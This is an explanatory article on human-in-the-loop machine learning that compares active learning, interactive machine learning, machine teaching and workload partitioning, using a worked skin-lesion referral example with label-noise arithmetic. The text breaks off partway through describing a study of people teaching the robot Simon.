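# Human-in-the-loop and centaur designs: how the person's role differs in active learning, interactive learning, machine teaching and divided workloads

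## Where people enter a machine-learning system

Human-in-the-loop machine learning covers methods in which a person's input is a planned part of how a model learns, or of how the finished system reaches its decisions. The person may label examples, correct the model's mistakes, choose what it learns from, or decide some cases in its place. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in such systems back to the "advice taker", a program that the computer scientist John McCarthy described in 1959.

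The "loop" in "human in the loop" once referred to a real circuit. In a remotely operated robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to motors, and a human operator can be part of that circuit. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the metaphor has since spread to systems with no such circuit, where it mostly hides what the people do. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives two examples of a person "in the loop". One is an annotator who labels the training examples a learning system is least certain about. The other is a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Because the annotator never meets an applicant and the manager never works with the training data, they will see different signs of any fault in the system, or none at all.

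### Classifiers, labels and errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, as a spam filter does with email. A clinic that photographs skin lesions might use one to decide whether to refer each patient to a hospital. Software gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious lesions. Only lesions that score above a certain cut-off should go to the hospital. The classifier applies that cut-off, but its designers don't know at the start where it is.

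Real dermatology is much more complicated than the invented clinic, which reduces the problem to one number to keep the arithmetic easy. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) also uses skin lesions as its running example, but its dermatologist has the patient's other clinical data to weigh as well as the image.

A label is the answer attached to an example, in this case "refer" or "do not refer". Training is the procedure that adjusts a classifier until its outputs fit the labels on a collection of examples as closely as possible. For the clinic, that means sliding the cut-off up or down. Punzi and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make small as an average penalty over the examples:

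R = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the score of lesion i, yᵢ is its label, f is the classifier, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. For example, if the classifier gets 14 of 200 labelled lesions wrong, R is 14/200, or 7%.

Two classifiers with the same error rate can make opposite mistakes. Suppose lesion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier's cut-off is 0.10 too high. Then, for one lesion in ten, the patient is sent home instead of to the hospital. A cut-off 0.10 too low also gives a 10% error rate, but every mistake is a needless hospital visit. Most patients would not consider these mistakes equally bad, and a designer who agrees can set a larger penalty for missed referrals.

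People may also supply the answers that a system treats as correct. Because people make mistakes, Punzi and colleagues use separate notation for the true answer, the machine's answer and the person's answer. Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming an *oracle*, an idealised answerer who gives the true label whenever asked. If a dermatologist mislabels one lesion in twenty, a classifier that reproduces her labels perfectly will have a measured error rate of zero and a true error rate of 5%. Nothing in the training data would reveal the gap, because the classifier's answers are checked only against her labels.

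### During training or during the decision

A person can act either while the model is learning or when a case comes up for a decision. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who reads the phrase "human in the loop" to ask which of the two it refers to. I think this is a good first step for anyone reading a product brochure, because the two kinds of input differ greatly in reach.

Suppose the clinic sees 10,000 lesions a year. If the dermatologist wrongly overrules the classifier on one of them, one patient suffers. If she gives a wrong label during training, and that label shifts a well-placed cut-off by 0.02, the classifier misroutes about 200 patients a year until somebody notices. The benefit of a good label also extends to many patients. Input at the decision point has a more limited effect, but it concerns a particular patient and can prevent a particular mistake.

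Wilson and colleagues add that the loop metaphor fits only the learning process, because there a person's feedback returns to the model and changes it. They also warn that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". A company could truthfully advertise human involvement because annotators labelled its system's data two years ago, even if nobody looks at the system's decisions today.

The two points can overlap, because some systems go on learning after they enter service. In others, a supervisor reviews last week's decisions and orders retraining, which helps future patients but not last week's. Corrections that users give a chatbot usually affect only the current conversation, which may be less than users expect. Punzi and colleagues note that developers update most deployed language models in separate, curated rounds, so a correction typed into a conversation does not normally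 alter the model's internal parameters at the time.

### Four questions that tell the arrangements apart

Apart from when the person acts, these designs differ mainly in who picks the case, what the person supplies, whether that input changes the model, and whose answer is final.

Who picks the cases matters because people can only correct what reaches them. Suppose the clinic's classifier uses a cut-off of 0.80, the correct cut-off is far lower, and the software forwards only lesions scoring between 0.75 and 0.85. The dermatologist will answer "refer" every time, which should make someone suspicious, but she will never see the lesions at 0.60 that the classifier wrongly fails to refer. If she could choose lesions from anywhere on the scale, she might find the problem in an afternoon, or she might spend that time on lesions that any beginner could sort.

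A person can supply as little as a single label, or can provide a rating of the model's output, a rule, a correction to the model's explanation, a whole training set, or a decision about a patient. Natarajan and colleagues criticize active learning, in which the model selects examples for a person to label, for assuming that people are happy to work as efficient labelling machines. For example, a dermatologist who knows why a lesion is harmless cannot explain the reason through a form with only two buttons.

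A person's input has a lasting effect only if it changes the model. Someone will have to repeat an unrecorded override the next time a similar lesion appears. If the clinic stores its overrides and retrains the model on them, each override becomes a label and, like any other label, can affect many later predictions, for better or worse.

Baum and Laux offer the sharpest test of whose answer stands, although they apply it only to systems already in operation. The person is a "gate" if the process can't produce an output without them, and a "switch" if it can but they are able to step in and change the result. In the clinic, a gate means that no referral decision takes effect until the dermatologist signs it, while a switch means that every decision takes effect at five o'clock unless she stops it. The two may look identical on an ordinary day, but when she is off sick, no decisions take effect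 under the gate and all of them do under the switch. Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither role guarantees any thought on her part, since someone who clicks "approve" on everything is still a gate.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify set-ups by how much the person and the program interact. They distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and a back-and-forth in which the program can consult the person repeatedly. They find that legal status and safety vary greatly among these set-ups.

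### Three classifications, and where they disagree

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control because it selects the examples. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system share control. Training runs in short cycles, and the person watches the model's behaviour and chooses what to correct next. In machine teaching, the person has control, already knows the target and chooses examples that convey it. This scale works well for training, but it has no obvious place for a dermatologist who takes over difficult lesions from a classifier that has finished learning.

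Punzi and colleagues start from the decision, and that dermatologist is at the centre of their scheme. They describe three paradigms:

- In *human overseeing*, the machine makes a prediction and the person accepts or rejects it.
- In *learning to abstain*, a routing rule gives each case either to the machine or to a person, and whoever receives the case decides it.
- In *learning together*, information runs both ways. The machine presents its reasons along with its prediction, the person corrects them, and the correction alters the machine's later behaviour.

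The survey by Punzi and colleagues leans heavily towards abstention, with 100 selected papers on that paradigm alone. It groups active learning, interactive learning and machine teaching under the heading "machines in control", whereas Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues put the human teacher in charge. Within that group, though, Punzi and colleagues rank the methods by control over learning and get the same order as Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, with machine teaching at the human end. Most of the disagreement is about what "control" refers to. A dermatologist who composes the entire training set has complete control over what the model is taught but no say in its decisions about later patients.

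The scheme is less consistent on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is then trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Punzi and colleagues list it within the first family of learning-together systems, but also say it stands in "stark contrast" to learning together because its communication runs only one way.

Natarajan and colleagues classify systems by who makes the decision. In a human-in-the-loop system, as they use the term, the AI decides and people guide or correct it. Their example is a video recommender that takes human feedback into account when choosing what to show. In an "AI-in-the-loop" system, the person decides and the AI assists. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the software flags that the patient has diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription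 or explains that the acute pain comes first. The physician could still treat patients without the software, but the recommender could not work without its AI.

This distinction affects how the systems should be tested. Accuracy may be a fair measure of the recommender, but Natarajan and colleagues want to judge the physician's assistant by whether patients do better. They also concede that the two types are more nested than separate. For example, checking for drug interactions is a well-defined task that suits automation, but it is part of general diagnosis, which is not. The clinic has the same nested structure if software does the scoring and a dermatologist has the final say on referrals.

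Some of Natarajan and colleagues' examples don't fit their division well. They classify fraud detection as automation, saying that AI flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them. But if nothing happens to a transaction until a human confirms, the human makes the final decision, and the case seems to belong under AI-in-the-loop. Interactive machine learning is also hard to place. Natarajan and colleagues discuss it under AI-in-the-loop, as a shift towards human involvement, whereas Punzi and colleagues group it with systems the machine controls, and Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues place it between machine and human control.

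These papers can give the same system opposite labels. Baum and Laux call a judge who consults a risk score and then rules on parole a human *in* the loop, since there is no ruling without the judge. By the test of Natarajan and colleagues, the same courtroom has an AI in the loop. Their usage has spread to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adopts the distinction and reserves "human-in-the-loop" for agents that act by themselves, with a person as supervisor, validator or point of escalation. Defining the term broadly, as any planned human input to training or decisions, avoids choosing between these usages, provided the four questions then supply the detail.

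*Workload partitioning* divides cases between a model and people. In *deferral*, the model passes a case to a person, who decides it. In a *centaur team*, a person and a model work on the same decision and the person makes the final choice. A *centaur model* learns from both outcome data and recorded human judgement, and can then decide with no person present. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) distinguishes centaur models from human-in-the-loop methods. The table gives the typical form of each arrangement, but real systems often combine several.

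| Arrangement | Who picks the case? | What does the person supply? | Does the input change the model? | Whose answer stands in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The model | A label | Yes | The model's |
| Interactive machine learning | The person, after seeing the model's behaviour | Labels and corrections | Yes, in short cycles | Usually the model's |
| Machine teaching | The person, who knows the target | A chosen set of examples | Yes | The model's |
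| Workload partitioning with deferral | A routing rule, fixed or learned | A decision on each deferred case | Only if the clinic retrains on it | The person's on deferred cases, the model's on the rest |
| Centaur team | Neither; both work on each case that arrives | The final choice | Only if the clinic retrains on it | The person's |
| Centaur model | The designers, when they collect judgements | Recorded judgements | Yes | The model's |

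## Active learning, where the model asks and a person answers

Labelling an example often takes much longer than collecting it. Settles (2010) notes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours. The clinic's camera produces 10,000 photographs a year, and the dermatologist may have time to label only a few dozen, so somebody has to choose which ones.

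In active learning, the model chooses which examples a person labels, with the aim of reaching a given accuracy with fewer labels. Settles illustrates the idea with 400 points that fall into two groups. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points got 70% of the remaining points right. When the 30 points were instead chosen for being close to the classifier's own boundary, it got 90% right. The gap was smaller on a real task, sorting online posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where accuracy was 81% with 30 selected labels and 73% with 30 random ones.

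### The loop

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, set out the standard cycle. In the clinic it would run like this:

1. The dermatologist labels a handful of photographs. The unlabelled ones form the pool.
2. The software trains a classifier on the labelled photographs.
3. The classifier processes every photograph in the pool, and a formula called the query strategy ranks them by how much a label would probably help.
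4. The dermatologist labels the photograph at the top of the ranking, or a batch of them.
5. The software moves those photographs into the labelled set, and training starts again.

The loop often ends when the money runs out, although in theory it continues until further labels stop helping. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed people who build text-processing systems and collected details of 33 recent projects. Of these, 39% stopped because they had spent the budget, 30% after testing the model on separate, carefully labelled examples, and only 12% used an automatic stopping rule. Annotators waited from under a minute to a week between rounds.

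Querying in batches avoids retraining after every answer, which can be slow. But the top hundred photographs in a ranking may be near-copies of one another, in which case the model learns nothing new from the dermatologist's labels after the first few. According to Settles, taking the top of the list generally works worse than taking a random batch, so better batch methods also require the examples to differ.

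In stream-based active learning, examples arrive one at a time instead of coming from a pool, and the software either requests a label for each one or skips it. A model can also compose its own examples. Settles describes a 1992 study in which Lang and Baum had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many of the images were hybrids that nobody could read. The same approach worked well for King and colleagues, whose laboratory robot chose mixtures of chemicals and tested whether yeast would grow in them. Unreadable queries weren't a problem there, because yeast either grows or doesn't, however odd the mixture. The materials for the robot's experiments cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated ones.

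### Choosing the next question

The most common query strategy is uncertainty sampling, which Settles traces to a 1994 paper on text classifiers by David Lewis and William Gale. It selects the example whose label the model is least sure of. If P(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to label y for example x, there are three usual ways to measure this:

- *Least confidence* selects the example with the largest value of 1 − P(ŷ|x), where ŷ is the most probable label.
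- *Margin sampling* selects the example with the smallest value of P(ŷ₁|x) − P(ŷ₂|x), the gap between the two most probable labels.
- *Entropy sampling* selects the example with the largest value of −Σ P(yᵢ|x) log P(yᵢ|x), which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the labels.

With only two labels, these formulas all select the example whose probability is closest to 0.5. In the clinic, that is the photograph nearest the current cut-off.

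With more than two labels, the three sampling methods can disagree. Suppose the clinic used "urgent", "routine" and "no referral". For one lesion the model gives these labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and for another it gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin sampling selects the first lesion because its two leading labels are only 0.01 apart. Least confidence selects the second because its leading label has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the first. Entropy sampling also selects the second, which has an entropy of 1.07, compared with 0.74 for the first. Settles suggests that margin sampling suits a designer who mainly wants fewer wrong classifications, but experiments comparing the three methods have had mixed results.

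Query by committee, which Settles credits to Seung and colleagues (1992), uses several models that all fit the labels collected so far but differ on other examples. The software queries the example on which they disagree most. Suppose the dermatologist has said "do not refer" for a lesion at 0.25 and "refer" for one at 0.50. Any cut-off between those scores fits both answers. The set of rules that fit all the labels so far is called the *version space*. If one committee member has a cut-off of 0.31 and another has 0.44, they disagree about every lesion in between. Any answer the dermatologist gives about one of those lesions shows that at least one of the two cut-offs is wrong, and both are wrong if the true cut-off lies outside their range.

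For larger committees, one measure of disagreement is vote entropy:

−Σ (V(yᵢ)/C) · log (V(yᵢ)/C)

Here V(yᵢ) is the number of members that vote for label yᵢ and C is the size of the committee. With four members, a 2–2 split scores 0.69, a 3–1 split scores 0.56, and a unanimous vote scores zero. Seung and colleagues used only two members, and Settles reports that two or three often work well in practice.

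Both strategies can waste questions on unusual examples. A photograph of a tattoo may confuse every model on the committee, but labeling it would do little to improve predictions for other patients. Density weighting is meant to prevent this by multiplying the uncertainty of each example by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Another method, expected error reduction, estimates how accurate the model would become after each possible answer to each possible question. This comes closest to what the designers care about, but it requires retraining the model once for every candidate label of every candidate example, which is usually too slow.

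### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The clinic has only one number to find, so the labels are easy to count. Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.37, which nobody at the clinic knows, and the designers want to find it to within 0.001. An error of that size would misroute at most about 10 of the 10,000 patients a year. For now, assume that the dermatologist is an oracle.

If she labels lesions at random, the labels show only that the cut-off lies somewhere between the highest-scoring "do not refer" and the lowest-scoring "refer". With 1,000 labels, neighbouring scores are about 0.001 apart on average. A cut-off placed midway between the highest "do not refer" and the lowest "refer" then has about an 86% chance of being within 0.001 of the truth, and 1,500 labels raise the chance to 95%. Almost all of these labels are redundant, because if a lesion scoring 0.50 needs referral, so does every lesion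 scoring 0.90 or more, and she may have labelled a hundred of those.

With active learning, she first sees a lesion at 0.50 and answers "refer", so the cut-off must be lower. She then sees one at 0.25 and answers "do not refer". She answers "refer" to the third, at 0.375, which leaves the interval from 0.25 to 0.375. Each answer halves the interval, and after ten answers its width is 1/1,024, just under 0.001. Uncertainty sampling produces roughly this sequence if the classifier always puts its cut-off in the middle of the remaining interval, because the lesion nearest the middle is then the most uncertain.

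In general, if ε is the error rate that the designers will tolerate, random labelling needs on the order of 1/ε labels and halving needs about log₂(1/ε). Making the tolerance ten times stricter would raise the random count from about 1,000 to about 10,000, but would add only three or four questions to the halving. The clinic still needs a large pool of photographs, so that there is always one near the middle of the interval, but those come free with the camera. (A teacher who already knew the cut-off could convey it with just two examples.)

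This exponential saving does not extend to every model. Settles reports that linear classifiers, which draw a straight boundary through several measurements at once, can need on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, no better than random labelling. But Freund and colleagues showed in 1997 that, under certain assumptions about how the true rule arises, query by committee needs on the order of d · log(1/ε) labels, where d measures how flexible the model is. This result, like the clinic's ten questions, depends on correct answers.

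### What wrong answers do to the count

If the dermatologist has a 10% chance of getting each answer wrong, whatever the lesion, the chance that all ten halvings go the right way is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Early mistakes do much more harm than late ones. If she wrongly answers "do not refer" about the lesion at 0.50, the search moves to the upper half of the scale and stays there. Every later lesion scores above 0.50 and needs referral, so even if she answers the next nine questions correctly, the cut-off ends up at about 0.50, which is 0.13 too high. The clinic then sends home about 1,300 patients a year who should have gone to hospital. A mistake on the tenth question moves the cut-off by less than 0.001. Nine "refer" answers in a row might at least prompt somebody to check her first answer.

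An obvious remedy is to ask each question five times and accept the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong. At a 10% error rate, this happens with probability 0.0086, so all ten halvings succeed with probability 0.9914¹⁰, or about 0.92. This method takes 50 answers instead of 10, which is still far fewer than a thousand.

However, this calculation assumes that the five errors are independent. A dermatologist who sees the same photograph five times in a week will probably make the same mistake five times, so the 50 answers would leave the chance of success at 0.35. Five different dermatologists would be better, but they may have learned from the same textbooks and so share some mistakes. If half of the 10% error rate comes from lesions that mislead all five and half from individual slips, majority voting raises the chance of success only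 to about 0.59.

Settles describes two ways to choose more carefully which questions to repeat and whom to ask. Sheng and colleagues repeated questions where the existing label looked doubtful, while Donmez and colleagues estimated each labeller's reliability during training and then queried only the more reliable ones. Both methods help with occasional mistakes, but not much with misconceptions that labellers share, because their agreement then makes them look reliable. Changing the query strategy doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Gonsior and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which no strategy was clearly more robust to label noise than the others.

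### Why the questions gather around the hardest cases

Assuming a flat 10% error rate makes active learning look better than it should. Dermatologists rarely hesitate over an obviously harmless spot and make most of their mistakes on borderline lesions, which are the ones uncertainty sampling selects for them to label.

Suppose the dermatologist is wrong on 30% of lesions within 0.01 of the correct cut-off, and on 1% of all others. Only 2% of lesions in a random sample fall in that band, so her error rate on the sample would be about 1.6%. In the halving search for 0.37, five of the ten questions fall in the band. Her expected error rate there is about 15%, nearly ten times as high, and the chance that she answers all ten correctly is only about 16%. Testing her on random photographs before the project would therefore badly underestimate her error rate in the search.

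Mistakes in the band also do less harm. If she wrongly answers "do not refer" at 0.375, the cut-off ends up about 0.005 too high, which affects 50 patients a year instead of 1,300. So when errors cluster around the cut-off, the model can still locate it roughly, but pinpointing it is very hard.

The most common obstacle for the active-learning users surveyed by Romberg and colleagues was handling hard annotation cases, followed by coordinating several annotators. Settles mentions a 2009 study by Baldridge and Palmer in which a domain expert got better results with actively selected examples and a novice with randomly chosen ones. This would make sense if the novice could answer easy questions correctly but had to guess at the hard ones.

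Hard questions may also take longer to answer, which a count of labels doesn't measure. Settles and colleagues recorded how long people took to annotate examples. They found that the time varied considerably between examples in some domains, and that strategies that ignored annotation time could do no better than random selection. Ten difficult lesions might take the dermatologist as long as forty easy ones. She may also get tired of the questions, since people tend to dislike answering an endless stream of them.

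### How noise can remove the advantage

Finding the majority view by asking more people takes far more answers when opinion is almost evenly split. Suppose that 52% of dermatologists would refer a certain lesion. A clinic would need to survey about 1,700 of them to have a 95% chance of identifying the majority view correctly. If the true figure is 51%, it would need to survey about 6,800, because halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of answers needed.

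Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, turned this into a general limit. A problem is "realizable" if some rule that the model could learn fits every label. As Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) restate the result in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, under arbitrary noise any active learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε² labels, where ε is the error that the designers will accept beyond that of the best available rule. For ε = 0.001, that means on the order of a million labels. Labelling randomly chosen examples takes the same order of labels, so the exponential saving disappears.

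In a simple example, all the clinic's lesions look identical, and the fraction that need referral is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The classifier can refer everybody or nobody, and the correct choice depends on which fraction is the true one. Because the lesions look the same, choosing carefully which ones to ask about doesn't help, and the clinic can only estimate the fraction from a sample, as in an opinion poll.

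Kääriäinen's second result is more troubling because the 1/ε² limit can hold even when every answer is correct, if no rule that the model can represent is exactly right. Suppose the designers have to choose between two flawed rules that fail on different patients. Even an infallible dermatologist can only tell them which rule is right about each patient she examines. To find out which rule fails less often overall, they have to estimate how common each kind of patient is by sampling, as in a poll.

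Active learning still reduces the number of labels needed exponentially if each label has the same independent probability, below one half, of being flipped and the model can learn the best possible rule. The clinic's flat 10% error rate is a case of this kind, which is why five repetitions were enough. But Kääriäinen doubts that such noise is any more realistic than no noise at all, and the example of the dermatologist who errs mainly on borderline lesions supports that doubt.

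For the clinic, I read these results as a warning about precision. Halving is efficient until it reaches the band in which dermatologists disagree. If that band extends 0.01 on either side of the cut-off, six or seven questions will reach it, and the remaining three or four will add very little precision. The software may not detect when it has reached this band. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that, when examples are spread nearly evenly, an active learner cannot effectively identify regions where two labels are almost equally good, although it should stop asking questions there.

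Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy let the finished classifier abstain. They count an abstention as slightly less of an error than a random guess, for example 0.49 instead of 0.50. For cut-off problems like the clinic's, the number of labels then grows only as the square of log(1/ε), whatever the noise. An abstention could send the patient to an expert, which would move part of the person's work from training to the decision. However, the guarantee contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the difference between the two error values. With p = 0.01 this factor is 10,000, which would cancel the whole reduction in labels at ε = 0.001. The result therefore matters mostly when ε is much smaller or p is larger.

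Other work looks for milder conditions on the model itself. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) presents an algorithm with guarantees comparable to those of earlier methods that needed a perfectly fitting model. It also gives an example in which the algorithm's condition holds even though no available rule comes close to fitting. These results rule out some of Kääriäinen's bad cases but not all of them, and a clinic with no labels has little way to check whether it is in one.

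### The collected labels are a biased sample

After the halving search, the clinic has ten labelled photographs. Four say "refer" and six say "do not refer", so a manager who used them to plan hospital appointments would expect to refer 40% of patients. The true figure is 63%, the share of lesions that score above 0.37. The labels are all correct, but the software chose the photographs because they were near the boundary, so they don't represent the clinic's patients.

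The same bias affects testing. Suppose the scoring software mistakenly gives pale melanomas, which lack the usual dark pigment, scores between 0.05 and 0.10, and that every lesion in that range is a pale melanoma. The clinic would wrongly send home 5% of its patients, or 500 a year. The halving search would not reveal this, because the lowest score it queries is 0.25. The final classifier would appear to make no errors, because it would agree with all ten of its training labels.

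If the dermatologist labelled 200 randomly chosen photographs, about ten would be pale melanomas, and she would find the fault in a day. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for identifying species in recordings and images, advises keeping a representative test set separate from the actively selected examples, because active selection can distort validation and the choice of thresholds. I think this is the most useful practical advice in the literature, but it adds a lot of labelling, since the clinic would need 200 labels to test a classifier that needed only ten for training.

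### What happened when researchers compared it with random selection

A training set built by active learning also suits the model that selected the examples. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) pointed out that labelled data often stay in use after the model they were collected for has been replaced, and tested what happens when a new model is trained on them. They used four collections of short texts, three types of classifier and several query strategies, and compared each result with the result of training on the same number of randomly selected examples.

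Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of the reported cases when the same type of model selected the data and was trained on them, but in only 37.5% when a different type of model was trained on them. In one of the larger losses, a neural network reached 65.2% accuracy on customer reviews with training data selected by a committee of another type of network, compared with 74.1% with randomly chosen data. For recognising names of people and places in text, however, active learning gave consistent gains even after a change of model.

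Lowell and colleagues also explained why it is hard to check whether active learning is working. In 75% of the combinations they tried, at least one query strategy beat random selection, but in practice a team has to pick its strategy before it has the labels. To find out that it picked badly, the team would also have to pay for labels on a large random sample, which is the expense it was using active learning to avoid.

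Those experiments used models that are now obsolete, and the inheritance problem seems to have eased. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) tested transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and found no significant risk in using data selected by one to train another, especially with larger amounts of data. This may be because these models start with much the same general knowledge of language. The selected data are still unrepresentative, however.

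It is less settled whether active learning beats random selection at all. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, tested four query strategies on five text collections, with seven ways of representing and classifying the texts and up to 5,000 labels. They measured performance by F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Active learning did worse than random selection in 51.82% of their measurements and lowered the score by 0.74% on average. With RoBERTa, the one transformer they trained from end to end, it did worse in only 7.71% of measurements, but the average gain was about 1%. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of query strategy, although most papers in the field propose new query strategies.

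Their results also varied with the number of labels. Active learning was erratic and sometimes harmful with few labels, when the savings should matter most. It was fairly safe with thousands of labels, but by then random selection worked almost as well. A team that uses active learning by default and stops labelling early is therefore taking a risk.

Studies comparing active learning strategies contradict each other, and Gonsior and colleagues suspect the cause is settings that nobody varied, such as the batch size, the starting set and the details of the software. Three earlier comparisons all favoured uncertainty-based strategies, but each recommended a different one. In another comparison, random selection beat most strategies in 89% of experiments. Gonsior and colleagues varied the settings together, running more than 4.6 million combinations across 92 datasets and 28 strategies. They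 conclude that two studies with different settings may agree only by coincidence.

People who have used active learning view it more favourably. Of the 33 projects in the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 28 had leaders who would use it again, and 67% rated its contribution as effective. Their answers deserve some weight, because real projects involve difficulties that simulations leave out. But the organisers sought respondents by writing to 601 people who had published papers on active learning, and probably few of the projects also labelled a random sample for comparison. A team whose project went well may not know whether choosing examples at random would have worked equally well.

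### Language models as labellers

Active learning was developed because human labels are expensive, but a language model can now produce a label for a tiny fraction of the cost. Some researchers have proposed replacing the human annotator with one entirely. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, the future trend that respondents named most often was using language models as annotators. But only two of the 33 projects used a model with more than a billion parameters in any role, and only 30% of respondents thought generative AI was a workable way to create training data for their own tasks. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate current use.

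Language models' labels can be unreliable, whatever their price. Romberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, which found that researchers using data labelled by language models would have drawn incorrect statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. Even mostly correct labels can lead to wrong conclusions if the errors lean in the same direction.

In the clinic example, suppose a model labels all 10,000 photographs as if the correct cut-off were 0.40 instead of 0.37. It gets 97% of them right, which may be better than a tired dermatologist would do. But all 300 errors are missed referrals, and a classifier trained on the labels will miss about 300 patients every year. Running the same model five times and taking the majority label will not help, because its answers would be much the same each time. A second model trained on similar data might share the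 error.

Because such a model can label every photograph overnight, the clinic no longer has much reason to choose ten of them carefully. The dermatologist's answers are still scarce, and she can use them to check the model's. If she labels 200 randomly chosen photographs, she should disagree with the model on about six, all in the same direction, which is strong evidence that its cut-off is too high. She could find the same fault faster by checking only lesions scored near 0.40, where the model is least certain. She would disagree with half of its labels within 0.01 of that score.

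That shortcut would again miss the pale melanomas, which the model may label "do not refer" with complete confidence. She therefore has to check some photographs at random, even though most of them are easy and the work is dull. At a minute each, 200 photographs would take her a little over three hours. She also has to decide what "refer" should mean for lesions her colleagues disagree about, since a model trained on their past decisions can reproduce the disagreement but has no authority to resolve it.

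## Interactive machine learning, where the person steers the questions

A dermatologist who suspects that the clinic's classifier misses pale melanomas can do little about it under active learning, because the software chooses which photographs she labels. In interactive machine learning, she sees the current model's output as she works. Her screen might show the photographs ranked by score, with a line at the cut-off. She can look anywhere in the ranking, correct whatever seems most important, watch the line move, and stop when she is satisfied.

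*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes model updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately after each input, in one respect and by a small amount, so people with no training in machine learning can find out by trial and error what their corrections do. Older projects were much slower. In one, machine learning specialists grouped protein structures and then met with biochemists, who told them that two proteins didn't belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted their settings and recomputed the groups for the next meeting. They eventually got so frustrated that they wrote algorithms for trying out many groupings in a single sitting.

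### Early systems

Maadi, Akbarzadeh Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, credit Ware and colleagues (2001) with the first attempt to involve people in machine learning. It was not strictly the first, since active learning already existed in the 1990s, but Ware and colleagues gave people a larger role by having subject experts build the classifier themselves.

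In 2003, Fails and Olsen presented Crayons, a program that learned to separate an object, such as a hand, from the rest of an image. The user painted a few strokes on the hand and a few on the background, and Crayons classified all the other pixels. If it got the edges of the hand wrong, the user painted there and Crayons classified the image again. Amershi and colleagues report that most users said they were looking for the parts the program had got wrong. This works well when the whole image fits on the screen, but a person can't spot every mistake among 10,000 lesions.

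The interface therefore matters a lot. CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers, originally displayed all the images, ranked by how well they matched. Users trained significantly better models when it displayed only the best and worst matches. They did better again, in the same amount of time, when they could undo their changes and return to earlier models. One participant compared working without this to typing without a backspace key.

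Users can also change what the model aims for. ManiMatrix displays a table of a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, and the user clicks on the kind of error that should become rarer. The clinic's manager could use a similar tool to ask for fewer missed referrals without searching for examples.

Training a system sometimes changes the user too. The Wekinator learns to turn gestures into sounds from a musician's examples of both. While training it, a professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Some students changed their goals to suit what the system could learn. That is harmless when designing a musical instrument, but it would be worse if a dermatologist gradually changed the criteria for referring patients to suit what a classifier could learn.

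A person who chooses the examples can find mistakes that the model's uncertainty doesn't reveal. Uncertainty sampling never reached the pale melanomas because the classifier was confident about them, but a dermatologist who knows that such lesions exist can search for them. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in *AnchorViz*, tested a visual tool for this kind of search. People using it found more errors than uncertainty sampling or stratified random sampling did. Early in training, they also built classifiers comparable to those from uncertainty sampling, with fewer labels. However, someone has to think to look for pale melanomas, whereas a random sample can turn up a problem nobody had imagined.

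### How people react to a robot's questions

In Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of two paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle above a square, whatever their sizes and whatever the colour of the square. The 24 shapes could form 552 ordered pairs. The teacher laid out a pair and told Simon whether it was a house, or tested him on it. Each person taught Simon in four ways:

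- In the silent mode, Simon never asked anything.
- In the constant mode, he asked about another pair after every label.
- In the conditional mode, he asked only if the last example had taught him nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible pairs would teach him nothing.
- In the invitation mode, he asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

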